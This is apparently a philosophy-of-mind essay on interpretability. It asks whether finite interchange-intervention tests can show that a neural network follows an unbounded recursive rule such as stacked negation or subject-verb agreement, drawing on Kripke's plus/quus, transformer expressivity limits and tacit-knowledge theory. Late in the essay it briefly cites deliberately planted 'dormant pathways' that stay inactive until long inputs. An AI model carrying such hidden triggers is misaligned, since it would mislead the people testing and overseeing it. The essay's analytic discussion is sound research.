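In the hundred sentences, a state takes part at most once in interpreting any one sentence. But in *Fa* not not not, the state for "not" should take part three times, each time after the first taking the result of its previous use as input. So a common cause for "not" has to be the same not only in different sentences but also at different points within one sentence.

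*Tacit Knowledge* (1997), a chapter on the debate between Wright and Davies, defends what Davies called the mirror constraint. It says roughly that the derivations in a theory of meaning should mirror the causal structure of a speaker's abilities. Deriving the meaning of *Fa* not not not uses the axiom for "not" three times. The speaker who counts negations is right about every sentence, but nothing in this speaker corresponds to those three steps.

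### One high-level model for each depth

Interchange interventions need a high-level model, and a rule that applies to its own output is difficult to fit into the formal theory of such models. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a given set of variables with a mechanism for each, and they assume that no variable depends on itself through a loop. Suppose the rule is negation, and a sentence's depth is the number of times "not" has been applied in it. A model for depth 3 needs four variables, one for the truth value of the simple sentence and one for the result of each negation. A sentence of depth 4 needs a fifth variable, which the model for depth 3 doesn't have.

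A recursive function can state the rule for every depth in one line, but Geiger and colleagues do not count recursive functions as computational models in the relevant sense, because such functions specify what a system computes without specifying causal steps. A single large model with a hundred variables, most of them unused for short sentences, would work only up to depth 99.

So an unbounded rule needs a family of models, one for each depth *n*:

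$$H_n:\qquad T_k = 1 - T_{k-1}\quad (k = 1,\dots,n), \qquad \text{output} = T_n$$

$T_0$ is the truth value of the simple sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and $T_k$ is the truth value after *k* negations. The family $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$ is infinite, but one short description defines every member. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) similarly defines a task as a family of problems, one for each input size, with a single finite description.

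The network's weights are the same for every *n*, but the alignment can differ. An experimenter who fits a separate alignment for each depth may get an IIA of 1 every time, even if the network has memorised a different procedure for each depth. Those scores would show that something carries the truth value at every depth, but not that the same thing does so each time.

The theory of Boolean circuits has a similar problem. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits. If the circuits may be unrelated, the family can contain hard-wired answers that no single program could produce. Theorists therefore often require uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must generate all the circuits. Altabaa and colleagues point out that some results about neural networks assume uniformity and others do not.

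For alignments, the corresponding requirement is one recipe that locates the high-level variables for inputs of every length:

$$A(n,k) = \big(\text{layer},\ \text{position},\ \text{direction}\big)$$

An alignment is uniform if a single rule gives the layer, position and direction for every depth *n* and every variable $T_k$, and the number of adjustable parameters in the rule does not grow with *n*. Two such rules are "layer 8, at the *k*th negation, along direction *v*" and "layer *k* + 2, at the last word, along direction *v*".

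The limit on parameters prevents the experimenter from joining separate alignments with "if *n* is 1, look here; if *n* is 2, look there". Twelve separately fitted rotations of a 256-dimensional state have 391,680 adjustable numbers, whereas one rotation used at twelve depths has only 32,640. Even so, a flexible enough formula could fit twelve depths by accident, so it is better to fit the rule on some depths and score it on others without refitting. This test matters even more when the new inputs are longer than any in the fitting set.

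An alignment can be uniform even if the variable takes different forms in different places. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. In some of these, the direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude stores the position. An experimenter who looked for identical patterns at every position would find nothing, but "the same direction, scaled by a fixed factor at each step" is still a uniform recipe. This encoding also suggests a practical limit on sequence length. If each vector were half as long as the previous one, the eleventh would be about a thousandth of the length of the first, and the network would need precise numbers to distinguish them.

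### A network that stops flipping after six negations

Suppose a network stores the truth value of the simple sentence and flips it at each of the first six "not"s. Every later "not" leaves the value unchanged. We invented this network, and the arithmetic that follows is our own.

The network is always right up to depth 6. At depth 7 it flips six times instead of seven and is wrong. At depth 8 it is right again, because the two missing flips would have cancelled out. So it is wrong at every odd depth from 7 on.

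The experimenter takes a base and a source of the same depth *n* and copies the truth value of the innermost clause, $T_0$, from the source into the base. Under the high-level model, the output should be the source's $T_0$ flipped *n* times. The network flips it at most six times, so the swap succeeds at exactly the depths where the network is correct without the intervention.

If all pairs have depths from 1 to 6, IIA is 1. If the depths from 1 to 12 are equally common, swaps fail at three of the twelve, and IIA is 9/12 = 0.75. If half of the pairs have depth 1, a quarter have depth 2, and each further depth is half as common as the one before, then

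$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{2^7} + \frac{1}{2^9} + \frac{1}{2^{11}} + \cdots\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{96} \approx 0.99$$

The last distribution is probably the most like ordinary text, where stacked negations are rare, and it makes the failure almost invisible. If the network stopped after 20 flips instead of six, only about one pair in 1.6 million would fail. (Whether *any* finite set of tests could rule out such a limit is a problem that Saul Kripke made famous.)

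The swap also has a weakness unrelated to sampling. Replacing the truth value of the innermost clause has the same effect as giving the network a different clause, so in this example IIA equals ordinary accuracy. The swap doesn't test each flip separately, so it doesn't reveal that two flips are missing at depth 8.

A swap between different depths can find them. Suppose we copy the truth value of a sentence with no negations into the base in place of $T_{n-1}$, the value just before the last "not". According to the high-level model, the output should be the opposite of the copied value. If the network stores truth values in the same way at every step, and the position of a "not", rather than anything in the copied state, determines whether it flips the value, then the swap always succeeds up to depth 6 and always fails after that.

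| Depths of the bases | Copying the innermost truth value | Copying into the place before the last "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, equally common | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 12, equally common | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Each further depth half as common | 0.990 | 0.984 |

This test requires a uniform alignment. If each depth had its own alignment, we would have no reason to expect a value taken from a sentence without negations to mean anything in a sentence with eight. The bottom row is still close to 1, however, because only one base in 64 is deeper than six. The obvious remedy is to report the score separately for each depth, which would give 1 for the first six depths and 0 for all deeper ones.

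### The same mechanism across steps or layers

Whether the invented network has one cause for depths 1 to 6, or six causes that happen to do the same thing, depends on how it is built.

A recurrent network applies the same weights to every word it reads. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, mentions a recurrent network that stores whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. If it stored the current truth value in the same way, one set of weights would produce every step from $T_{k-1}$ to $T_k$. Geiger and colleagues point out that one can sometimes unravel a system with a loop by giving each moment its own variables, and the models $H_1, H_2, H_3, \dots$ unravel a single loop in this way.

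This is the clearest case of one cause for a recursive rule, but reusing weights doesn't guarantee it. The state might also contain a count of the words so far, and a different group of units might do the flipping at each count. The network would apply the same weights at every step, but damaging one group would affect only the fourth negation.

Most large language models are transformers, which process their input through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions by a weighted average called attention, and then transforms the result. Each layer has its own weights, which all positions in that layer share.

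*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) shows how a network can handle successive nesting depths in successive layers. The network checks whether brackets of several types match, as they do in "( [ ] )" but not in "( [ ) ]", when they are nested at most *D* deep. In each round, it finds the nearest brackets that are still unmatched and cancels those that form a pair. In the first example, the first round cancels the square brackets and the second cancels the round ones. If any bracket is left after *D* rounds, the string is not well formed.

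*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves a related result for grammars without recursion. The number of layers in its construction grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar, with simple structures in the lower layers and more complex ones above. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes. The construction is a little like Evans's list theory because new shapes require new neurons.

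Suppose a transformer handles the first negation in layer 1, the second in layer 2, and so on up to layer 6. One can argue that this is not one cause, because Davies asked for a component that operates as a common factor in all the transitions, and here there are six components. They would be separate even if they all performed the same operation. For example, damage to layer 5 could destroy the ability to handle a fifth negation while the model still handled sentences with up to four correctly.

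The layers, however, are shared between sentences, unlike separate entries in a list. A sentence of depth 6 uses the same first three layers as a sentence of depth 3, so the responses to them share much of their causal history. Layer 1 takes part in the response to every sentence that contains "not". In the high-level model, all six layers also carry out the same operation, and "at layer *k*, along direction *v*" may be a uniform alignment for all of them. If causal explanation can ignore which physical part carries out an operation, as causal abstraction does, the six layers look like one mechanism used six times.

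We could compare these answers using Davies's idea of revision, by training the network on sentences with a single "not" until that "not" no longer flips the truth value, and then testing it on *Fa* not not. If one set of weights does all the flipping, neither negation should now flip the truth value. If training has changed only layer 1, layer 2 will still flip it, and the answer will be wrong by the new rule. If the change doesn't carry over to the second negation, that would be fairly good evidence for separate causes. If it does, that would be weaker evidence for a single cause, because training might have changed several layers at once.

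It seems right to call six independent layers six causes of the same type. Their similarity explains why one recipe finds the truth value at every depth, but the similarity itself comes from how the network was trained, not from anything inside it. If each of the six layers handles one negation, the network can flip the truth value at most six times, like the network in the worked example. Whatever we call the layers, they therefore cannot be the cause of correct responses at every depth. A transformer would need a different method for that.

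### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A network can evaluate stacked negations only if it can tell an odd number of them from an even number. We can generalize the problem by adding a word "indeed" that doesn't change the truth value, so that *Fa* not indeed not is also a sentence. If we write 1 for "not" and 0 for "indeed", evaluating the sentence requires the network to solve a standard problem called PARITY, which is to decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

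"Indeed" matters because, without it, the correct answer depends only on the truth value of *Fa* and the length of the sentence. Transformers receive information about the position of each word, and if this information distinguished odd from even positions, a network could solve the task without flipping any truth values. If we tested only stacks of "not", we could easily mistake this shortcut for the rule.

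Hahn first considers transformers with hard attention, in which each attention unit attends only to the position with the highest score. He proves that no such transformer can solve PARITY for every input length. In the main step, he shows that one can fix a small share of the words, say a tenth, so that they draw the network's attention. The output then depends on at most *c* of the remaining words, where *c* doesn't grow with input length. In a long enough sentence, at least one of the words that weren't fixed therefore has no effect on the output. Changing that word from "indeed" to "not" reverses the right answer but doesn't change the network's answer. The proof doesn't assume anything about numerical precision, or even that the internal states consist of numbers.

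Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions. Hahn proves that in these transformers, changing any one word except the last changes the final state by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the input. So in very long inputs, odd and even numbers of negations lead to nearly the same state. If the network's final prediction changes smoothly with that state, its probabilities for the next symbol in PARITY approach chance.

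This doesn't prove that the answers must be wrong, because a difference of one thousandth is enough to give the right answer if the network can detect it reliably. Hahn explains that proving a similar limit on accuracy for logical formulas would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

Precision therefore matters. A number with *p* bits has at most 2^*p* values, so distinguishing all counts up to a million takes 20 bits. Theorists often let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough for counts like these. Altabaa and colleagues report that soft-attention transformers then compute only functions in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed number of layers and some gates that test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. PARITY is in TC⁰, so this result does not rule out computing it. If the precision is the same for every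 input length, they compute only functions in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates, and PARITY is not in it.

Other recursive patterns need different resources, even within subject-verb agreement. In "the keys that the man that the dogs chase owns are rusty", each subject has its own verb, and the last subject gets its verb first. If a singular subject opens a round bracket and a plural subject opens a square one, the pattern is "[ ( [ ] ) ]", and each verb must close the right type of bracket. By contrast, "the key to the cabinets in the rooms is" can become longer without adding to the subjects that still need a verb.

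With only one type of bracket, a network can count instead of matching pairs. It counts the opening and closing brackets so far and checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. Altabaa and colleagues describe C-RASP, a programming language whose programs move information between positions only by such counting and can be turned directly into soft-attention transformers. The same program checks one bracket type at every depth, so no layer has to be set aside for the seventh level. With two types, counting no longer works, because "( [ ) ]" contains the right number of each bracket in the wrong order.

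The table combines the results that Altabaa and colleagues collected or proved. "Not excluded" means that the result gives only an upper limit.

| Kind of transformer or program | PARITY | Brackets up to a fixed depth | One bracket type, any depth | Two bracket types, any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, looking only at earlier words | No | Yes | No | No |
| Soft attention, finite precision | No | Not excluded | No | No |
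| Soft attention, precision grows with the logarithm of length | Not excluded | Yes | Yes | Not excluded |
| C-RASP programs | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If C-RASP cannot express a rule, that means only that counting is not enough, since a transformer may have other methods. More limited systems can fail even when the nesting depth is fixed. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) discusses a logic that can define correct bracketing up to depth 1 but not up to depth 2.

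Recurrent networks have different limits. According to work that Hahn summarises, simple recurrent networks with finite precision can recognise every pattern that needs only a fixed, finite memory, such as PARITY, which needs a single bit. No fixed memory is enough to match two types of brackets nested to any depth, because *D* open brackets can occur in 2^*D* different sequences. With unlimited precision, recurrent networks can do this too.

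Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so there are some recursive rules that no real transformer can compute in a single pass. A defender of tacit knowledge can treat this as a limit on performance, like a speaker's short memory, because giving a network more digits leaves its weights and method unchanged. It therefore makes sense to say that the same mechanism would handle longer inputs if it had more digits. A limit on the number of layers can't be treated this way, because an added layer needs new weights, and the existing layers don't determine what those weights should be.

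A proof that some transformer can solve a problem doesn't show that training will find it. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 symbols, using up to 65,536 examples, and on PARITY the networks failed to fit even the training data. They attribute this to a difficulty in training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express. A likely reason is that changing any one of the *n* symbols changes the answer. In their summary of Hahn and Rofin (2024), solutions for such functions are sharp and isolated, so small changes to the weights make them much worse and training is unlikely to find them. Across all the tasks, the theories' predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success.

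All these limits concern a single pass through the network. When a language model writes out intermediate steps, it runs the same weights again for each new word, and Altabaa and colleagues note that with enough steps a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. A model that wrote down the truth value after each "not" could use one mechanism for every negation, much as a recurrent network does. The variable $T_k$ would then appear in the text, where an experimenter could change "true" to "false" and see whether the next line changed to match. If it didn't, the model would be getting the truth value from somewhere else.

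## The argument that finite tests cannot establish an unbounded rule

A network that stops flipping truth values after six negations passes every test that stops at six. Testing up to 20 negations would expose it, but another network could stop at 21, and so on for any limit. This suggests a general argument:

1. Anyone who tests a system runs finitely many interventions, so one of the tested inputs is the longest. Call its length *L*.
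2. The rule in question covers inputs longer than *L*.
3. For any such rule there is a rival rule that gives the same answers up to length *L* and different answers beyond it. There is also a possible mechanism that follows the rival and would get the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the tests.
4. If two mechanisms would both get a certain score, the score doesn't favour either over the other.
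5. Nothing else about the system favours either of them.

The first four premises imply that even a perfect score doesn't favour the unbounded rule over this rival. Together with the fifth, they imply the stronger conclusion that there is no reason to say that the system has a common cause for the rule rather than for the rival.

Premise 4 follows from the ordinary mathematics of evidence. If *R* is the hypothesis that the system follows the unbounded rule and *R′* the hypothesis that it follows the rival, then

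$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{score})}{P(R' \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid R)}{P(\text{score} \mid R')} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}$$

Both hypotheses predict the score equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The test therefore does not change how much more probable *R* is than *R′*.

### Plus and quus

The argument descends from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic claims that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, called quus:

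$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the sceptic is right, the person should answer "5" when asked for 68 + 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants that the person calculates correctly and remembers everything. He is asking which fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus, not how anyone could know what they meant. Kripke's problem is therefore about what there is to know, while the five premises are about evidence. The problem bears on premise 5, because if no fact separates the rule from its rival, no evidence can.

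One can reply that the person was always disposed to say "125", which rules out quus but not another of Kripke's functions, "skaddition". Skaddition equals the sum for all numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and 5 for all others. No answer the person would ever give can distinguish addition from skaddition, because, in Kripke's words, "not only my actual performance, but also the totality of my dispositions, is finite".

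Guardo (2021) points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* that the problem is how much of addition a person's dispositions cover, not how many dispositions the person has. Even infinitely many dispositions could cover only a finite part of addition. For example, someone might be disposed to answer "4" to "2 + 2" after one second, after one and a half seconds, and so on, without having any disposition concerning numbers with a trillion digits.

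Kripke argues that appealing to a machine does not establish which unbounded rule is being followed. A real calculator accepts only numbers that fit into its memory, and its parts eventually break. Saying that it would add any two numbers if it didn't run out of memory or break doesn't solve the problem, because what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer meant it to compute. The problem is harder for a trained network, since nobody designed its algorithm.

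Kripke's main objection to dispositions is instead that they are facts about what someone *would* say, whereas meaning plus by "plus" settles what they *ought* to say. Unlike the problem of finite coverage, this objection matters less when the claim is that a network's answers have a common cause. An experimenter takes the standard of correctness from the high-level model and asks whether one state in the network explains its answers, so they don't have to explain why "are" is the right verb after "the keys".

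### Rival mechanisms and rival descriptions

Interventions do rule out many rival explanations that behavioural tests can't. A network that stores a separate answer for every sentence up to length *L* gives the same answers on those sentences as a network with one state for number, but it fails the interchange interventions. So an experimenter who finds perfect IIA has learned much more than that the network answers correctly.

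An interchange intervention can only copy states that the network reaches on the chosen inputs. Suppose a network has one state that represents whether the subject is singular or plural, and also a unit that counts words. When the count goes above 50, this unit blocks the number state and the network always produces "is". If no tested input has more than 50 words, the unit never acts, and every swap of the number state can succeed. The experimenter has then found a common cause of all the tested responses, but not of all the responses the rule covers.

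One could look for a more basic mechanism that guarantees the right behaviour at every length. Kripke considers a version of this for addition, in which a person may mean plus because they follow a rule for counting. They count out *x* marbles, count out *y* marbles, push the heaps together and count the lot. The sceptic replies that by "count" the person may always have meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for small heaps. The same doubt applies to each part of a network, since a counting unit that behaves correctly on every tested input might still fail on longer ones.

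In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras (2023) raises a problem that would remain even if no blocking unit existed. He considers the view that to know a grammar tacitly is, roughly, to be in a brain state that causes the speaker to interpret expressions as the grammar does, other things being equal. The view needs the qualification "other things being equal" because nobody could understand a noun phrase 300 trillion words long, whatever grammar they know.

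A "bent" grammar could agree with English on every whole sentence and on every shorter phrase under 100,000 words, but give absurd meanings to longer phrases. It might give an enormous description beginning "the swan boat race trophy case lock key" the same meaning as "the cat". The speaker wouldn't interpret the description that way, but wouldn't manage to interpret it correctly either. If "other things being equal" excuses the failure to fit English, it seems to excuse the failure to fit the bent grammar too. The same brain state therefore counts as knowledge of both grammars.

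The word-counting unit would be a rival mechanism, whereas Balcarras's bent grammar is a rival description of one mechanism. Evans and Davies seem able to reject the bent grammar, since they require a speaker's inner causes to match the steps by which a grammar derives its results. Balcarras tests their view on Floyd, an invented speaker whose language really is bent. For Floyd, every definite description of at least 100,000 words means the same as "the cat". A second grammar differs only in that these descriptions mean the same as "the mouse". Evans and Davies could say that a mechanism in Floyd's brain leads from such descriptions to the content "cat", and that none leads to "mouse".

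Balcarras asks what gives an inner state the content "cat". If the theory defines the state by its role among other inner states, he argues, we can relabel them all together so that the second grammar fits as well. If the states are ordinary beliefs, the theory is false, because someone who learns the axioms of their own phonology in a class doesn't automatically come to believe everything that follows from them.

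In an interchange experiment, the alignment supplies these labels. A bent alignment would match the usual one on every state reached so far, but would label "singular" states "plural" if only longer inputs produce them. It would be harder to defend than Balcarras's relabelling, because a network's final output is a word such as "is" or "are", which anyone can read. If the network also produced the right verbs for long inputs, the bent alignment would predict the wrong effects for swaps on those inputs. But nobody has run those swaps, so this answers Balcarras only if we assume that the network gives the right outputs beyond *L*.

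### More memory and more time

Jerry Fodor replied to Kripke in *A Theory of Content* (1990) by comparing rules with the ideal gas law. The law describes molecules that take up no space, and chemists use it even though nobody knows what the world would be like if such molecules existed. Fodor thought it could likewise be true that a person with unlimited memory would give the sum of any two numbers, even if nobody knows what else would be different about that person. Chomsky's distinction between speakers' knowledge of their language (competence) and their use of it (performance) has a similar role in linguistics.

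On this reply, premise 5 is false. Two mechanisms that behave alike up to length *L* may still differ in what they would do with more resources, and this difference could be a fact about the system now.

Kripke had already considered a version of this reply and argued that we can describe the extra resources in only two ways. We could describe them physically, as extra brain matter and a longer life. But then, he says, we have no idea what would happen, and the person might go mad or start to follow a quus-like rule. Or we could say that the person gets whatever they need to carry out their intentions about large numbers. Then they would give the sum, but only because we have assumed that they intend to add, which was the point in dispute.

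The first difficulty arises with real language models. GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 input positions. To work out what it would do with an input of 2,000 tokens, we must first decide what the missing vectors are. We could repeat the old ones, continue whatever pattern they seem to follow, or train new ones. These choices could easily lead to different answers, and the existing weights don't determine which extended network counts as GPT-2.

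Extra numerical precision looks safer because it leaves the weights alone, but it can change the behaviour too. Imagine a recurrent network that stores true as 1 and false as −1. At each "not", it multiplies the stored value by −0.99 and rounds the result to one decimal place. It answers correctly as long as the stored value is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Since 0.99 rounds to 1.0, the value never shrinks, and the network can process any number of negations. If we give it unlimited precision, the value shrinks by one per cent at each step. After 69 negations its size is

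$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.4998$$

and the network fails. Here the idealisation *removes* the ability that it was supposed to reveal.

The gas law is better supported because real gases fit it more closely as they become less dense. An idealisation about a network needs similar support. If only a lack of some resource stops the network from following the rule, giving it more of that resource should extend the range of lengths it handles correctly.

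Guardo's Privilege Argument develops a question that Paul Boghossian raised in 1989. A person who is disposed to add correctly when sober and rested may also be disposed to add incorrectly when drunk or exhausted. The person has both dispositions at the same time, so why should only the first determine what they mean by "plus"? Choosing the first because it gives the right answers would be circular. Guardo compares this with neuroscience, where people who say that general knowledge is stored in the neocortex have to explain what is special about the neocortex. He thinks that people who say dispositions determine meaning need a similar explanation and can't give one.

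For a network, the mechanism can sometimes provide the explanation. A recurrent network that stopped only because it ran out of time needs no new weights to continue, so assuming more time is a fairly harmless idealisation. Even then, the experimenter must already know that the existing weights would handle the extra steps correctly. Idealisation therefore makes the unbounded claim meaningful for some networks, but it provides very little evidence that the claim is true.

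### Long sums from short steps

People add large numbers column by column, carrying as they go, rather than looking up the result. Jared Warren (2020) replies that this is how a finite person can have a disposition that covers all of addition.

Guardo describes Warren's reply in three stages. Most people can give the sum of two small numbers at once. To add 1,091 and 2,906, they work column by column (1 + 6, 9 + 0, and so on) until they have 3,997. For two numbers with a trillion digits, nobody would live long enough to finish. But a person is still disposed to do what each column requires, and these linked dispositions make up a "composite" disposition to give the right sum. In Guardo's example, an extremely slow adder would die before reaching the fourteenth column of a long sum, but can certainly do the 1 + 3 that the column requires.

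Each column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different steps. Someone who masters these steps, and who writes down the digits and moves to the next column correctly, can in principle add numbers of any length.

This is also a denial of premise 5, because it points to a fact about the system's steps that its answers up to length *L* don't settle. It is much more informative than the appeal to extra memory because it specifies which finite set of abilities is supposed to produce the unbounded one. It also fits the idea of a common cause well, because the system uses the same few abilities in every sum.

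But the 200 cases don't include any facts about how the steps connect. A person who follows skaddition might handle all 200 correctly and still write "5" on reaching the thousandth column. To exclude this, we need to know that what the person does in a column depends only on the digits and the carry, and not on how many columns came before. That is a claim about every column, including those that nobody will reach. Composition therefore moves the problem to a single, more manageable claim, that the step doesn't depend on position. (Testing a single step directly is one way to gather evidence for this claim.)

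Small errors also add up. A person or network that gets each column right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently, gets a sum of 1,000 columns right only 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so it is more likely to give a wrong answer than the correct one. Warren therefore counts only answers that a person would give in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and would arrive at again on rechecking. Guardo objects that this shows at most that "plus" means plus if these dispositions determine meaning, not that they do determine it.

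This objection carries less weight for tacit knowledge of a rule. An experimenter could single out the reliable step simply because it explains the successes, while a separate source of noise explains the failures. The experimenter can check this explanation by finding that source. But philosophers haven't agreed that composition answers Kripke. Reinikainen argues in *Kripkenstein semanttista realismia vastaan* that the infinity problem remains open despite several attempts to solve it.

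### The extra machinery that a rival needs

The word-counting network has everything a normal network needs for agreement, plus a unit that counts words and blocks the number state when the count reaches 51. A natural reply is that we shouldn't believe in this extra unit until somebody finds it. This is another way to reject premise 5, on the grounds either that the simpler hypothesis was more probable from the start or that we can inspect the system for the extra parts.

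Kripke replied to appeals to simplicity that we can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses, but not to learn what fact the hypotheses are about. That is a reasonable objection if the question is what someone meant by "plus". But the hypothesis that a network contains a unit that blocks number after 50 words is about something definite, and it is either true or false. According to Balcarras, Chomsky made a similar point about brains in 1986, when he imagined that scientists might find neural mechanisms that correspond to the principles of one grammar but not to those of an equivalent one.

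Simplicity can also explain why tests are worth running at all. Suppose that before any tests we give the unbounded rule a probability of 1/2. We divide the rest among rivals that fail beyond some depth *k*, with each rival half as probable as the one before: 1/4 for the rival that works only at depth 1, 1/8 for the one that works up to depth 2, and so on. If a system then passes reliable tests at every depth up to 6, all the rivals that fail earlier are out. The remaining rivals had a total probability of 1/64, so the probability of the unbounded rule is now

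$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/64} = \frac{32}{33} \approx 0.97$$

The tests have raised the probability of the unbounded rule from 0.5 to 0.97. This doesn't contradict premise 4, because the unbounded rule is still 64 times as probable as the rival that works up to depth 6, as it was before the tests. The increase comes entirely from eliminating rivals that fail earlier, and the remaining rivals are improbable because of our initial assumptions. If we had assumed that late failures were more common, giving the rivals shares of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of their half, the same tests would have raised the probability only to 6/7, or about 0.86. If we had initially given the unbounded rule a probability of zero, its probability would still be zero.

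So how much the tests support the unbounded rule depends on whether it is simpler than a rule with a limit, and for many networks it isn't. If a transformer handles each negation in a separate layer, it would need more layers to continue past six negations but no extra machinery to stop there, so the rule with a limit is simpler. The unbounded rule is simpler when a recurrent network reuses one step for every negation. Experimenters therefore have to judge simplicity by how much machinery each rule would need in the particular network, rather than by how long the rule is when written in English.

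Another difficulty is that the brain may contain machinery that ordinary inputs never activate. Balcarras thinks that evidence could show that a speaker's brain contains a bent rule for expressions over 100,000 words, even though this part never "kicks in". He uses this possibility to argue that we can't *define* a speaker's language as the one with the most natural grammar. He also describes two kinds of grammar that generate the same language, although one has exponentially larger rules, and the brain might use that one.

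Liu and Chen's dormant pathways show that such a divergence is possible in actual networks, not only in philosophers' examples. Liu and Chen planted these pathways deliberately, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce a unit that stays inactive until the fifty-first word. But trained networks contain parts whose behaviour on long inputs was never corrected during training, and these parts could cause a divergence even if no part has the function of producing one.

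Simplicity therefore favors an unbounded rule only when the mechanism found so far would need an extra part to make it stop at some limit, and even then simplicity is a fallible reason.

### Bounded rules and the size of languages

The most cautious reply is to restrict the claim to the lengths tested. An experimenter who has tested subjects of up to 20 words can say that the network has a common cause for agreement in subjects up to that length. This denies premise 2, since the rule no longer covers anything longer than *L*. Every rival in premise 3 is consistent with the restricted claim, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose between them.

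The restricted claim is still worth making. Evans's language has only 100 sentences, yet we can clearly ask whether a speaker of it has one state for each name or one for each sentence. Experimenters can use interventions to answer the same question about English subject phrases of up to 20 words. But a bounded domain can still be far too large to test completely. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ strings of exactly 20 words. Even if only a tiny share of them are grammatical subjects, the experimenter has to sample. The restriction removes the need to extrapolate to longer subjects, but all the problems of sampling remain.

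The restricted claim may also seem arbitrary, because the 20-word limit comes from the experiment rather than from the network or from English. If the network handles 21 words in the same way, the claim is true but leaves out something important about how the network works.

One could defend a restriction by denying that English has infinitely many sentences. Most linguists think it does, because any sentence seems to allow a longer one. "It rained" can become "She said that it rained", then "He thinks that she said that it rained", and so on. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, in *Recursion and the Infinitude Claim* (2010), reply that this argument assumes what it should prove. It works only if lengthening a grammatical sentence in this way always gives another grammatical sentence, however long the first one was. Speakers can confirm this for sentences they can read, but not for sentences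 with a billion words.

Pullum and Scholz point out that a grammar can be a set of conditions that every sentence must meet, such as "a verb has the number of its subject", rather than a procedure for generating sentences. These conditions don't determine how many sentences there are, and Pullum and Scholz don't conclude that English is finite. Langendoen and Postal, by contrast, argued in 1984 that natural languages are too large for any grammar that generates sentences by a procedure. Balcarras notes that they still allowed that a speaker might have such a grammar for part of the language.

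The five premises do not require English to be infinite, since Premise 2 requires only that the rule cover some inputs longer than *L*. If the longest English sentence had a trillion words, a test that stopped at 50 words would still leave nearly all lengths unexamined, and a rival rule could diverge at 51 words. A finite limit would help an experimenter only if the tests could reach it. Treating a grammar as a set of conditions is more helpful, because we can then claim that a network applies the agreement condition to *whatever* sentences it receives, without saying how many there are. But this claim also covers sentences longer than *L*, so it needs support from something other than the tests.

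### A true claim that explains little

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues don't deny any of the five premises. They distinguish whether a claim about a mechanism is true from whether it explains. If we want to understand one precisely specified relation between inputs and outputs, in one system at one time, then an algorithm that predicts the effects of every admitted intervention gives us all the causal explanation we could ask for. On this view, the restricted claim about subjects of up to 20 words may be true without any idealisation.

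But Geiger and colleagues think we almost never want to know only this. We usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to predict the rest. We may also want to know what it will do after more training. Most tasks are also open-ended, so nobody can list all the cases in advance. For these purposes, they argue, the system has to implement the algorithm in a way that lets it apply the same algorithmic template to an open-ended range of inputs.

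Their example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and says whether both pairs match or neither does. We might suppose that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. A child who does this and can tell "up" arrows from "down" arrows should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the same comparison applies. If the child fails, the inner state we took to represent sameness represents it only within a limited domain, at best. The original claim about shapes and faces may still be true, but it explains much less than we thought.

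Geiger and colleagues mention similar evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating the causal variables of a task helped to predict whether a model would succeed on variants of it. For example, if the task is to decide whether a price lies between two others, the variants might give the prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, models succeeded when they matched the new input to a procedure they already used.

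This view also affects how we should describe a network that fails at some length. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that fits a simple algorithm except that it treats one pair of different items as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits the network exactly, so, strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated one. They suggest that the simple algorithm may still be the better explanation, for instance because simple algorithms tend to predict more or because a larger system corrects the exception as an error. Similarly, if a network handles agreement correctly up to 40 words and then fails, a rule with a limit of 40 fits it exactly. To call the later answers *mistakes*, we need a reason to prefer the unbounded rule although it fits less well. Correction would be one such reason, but we don't have it if the network always fails beyond 40 words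 and never corrects itself.

One answer to the finite-test argument is to require that the claim cover an open-ended range of inputs. The unbounded claim is then a risky prediction, because the next, longer input could refute it. No number of successful predictions makes the claim certain, but that is true of most claims in science.

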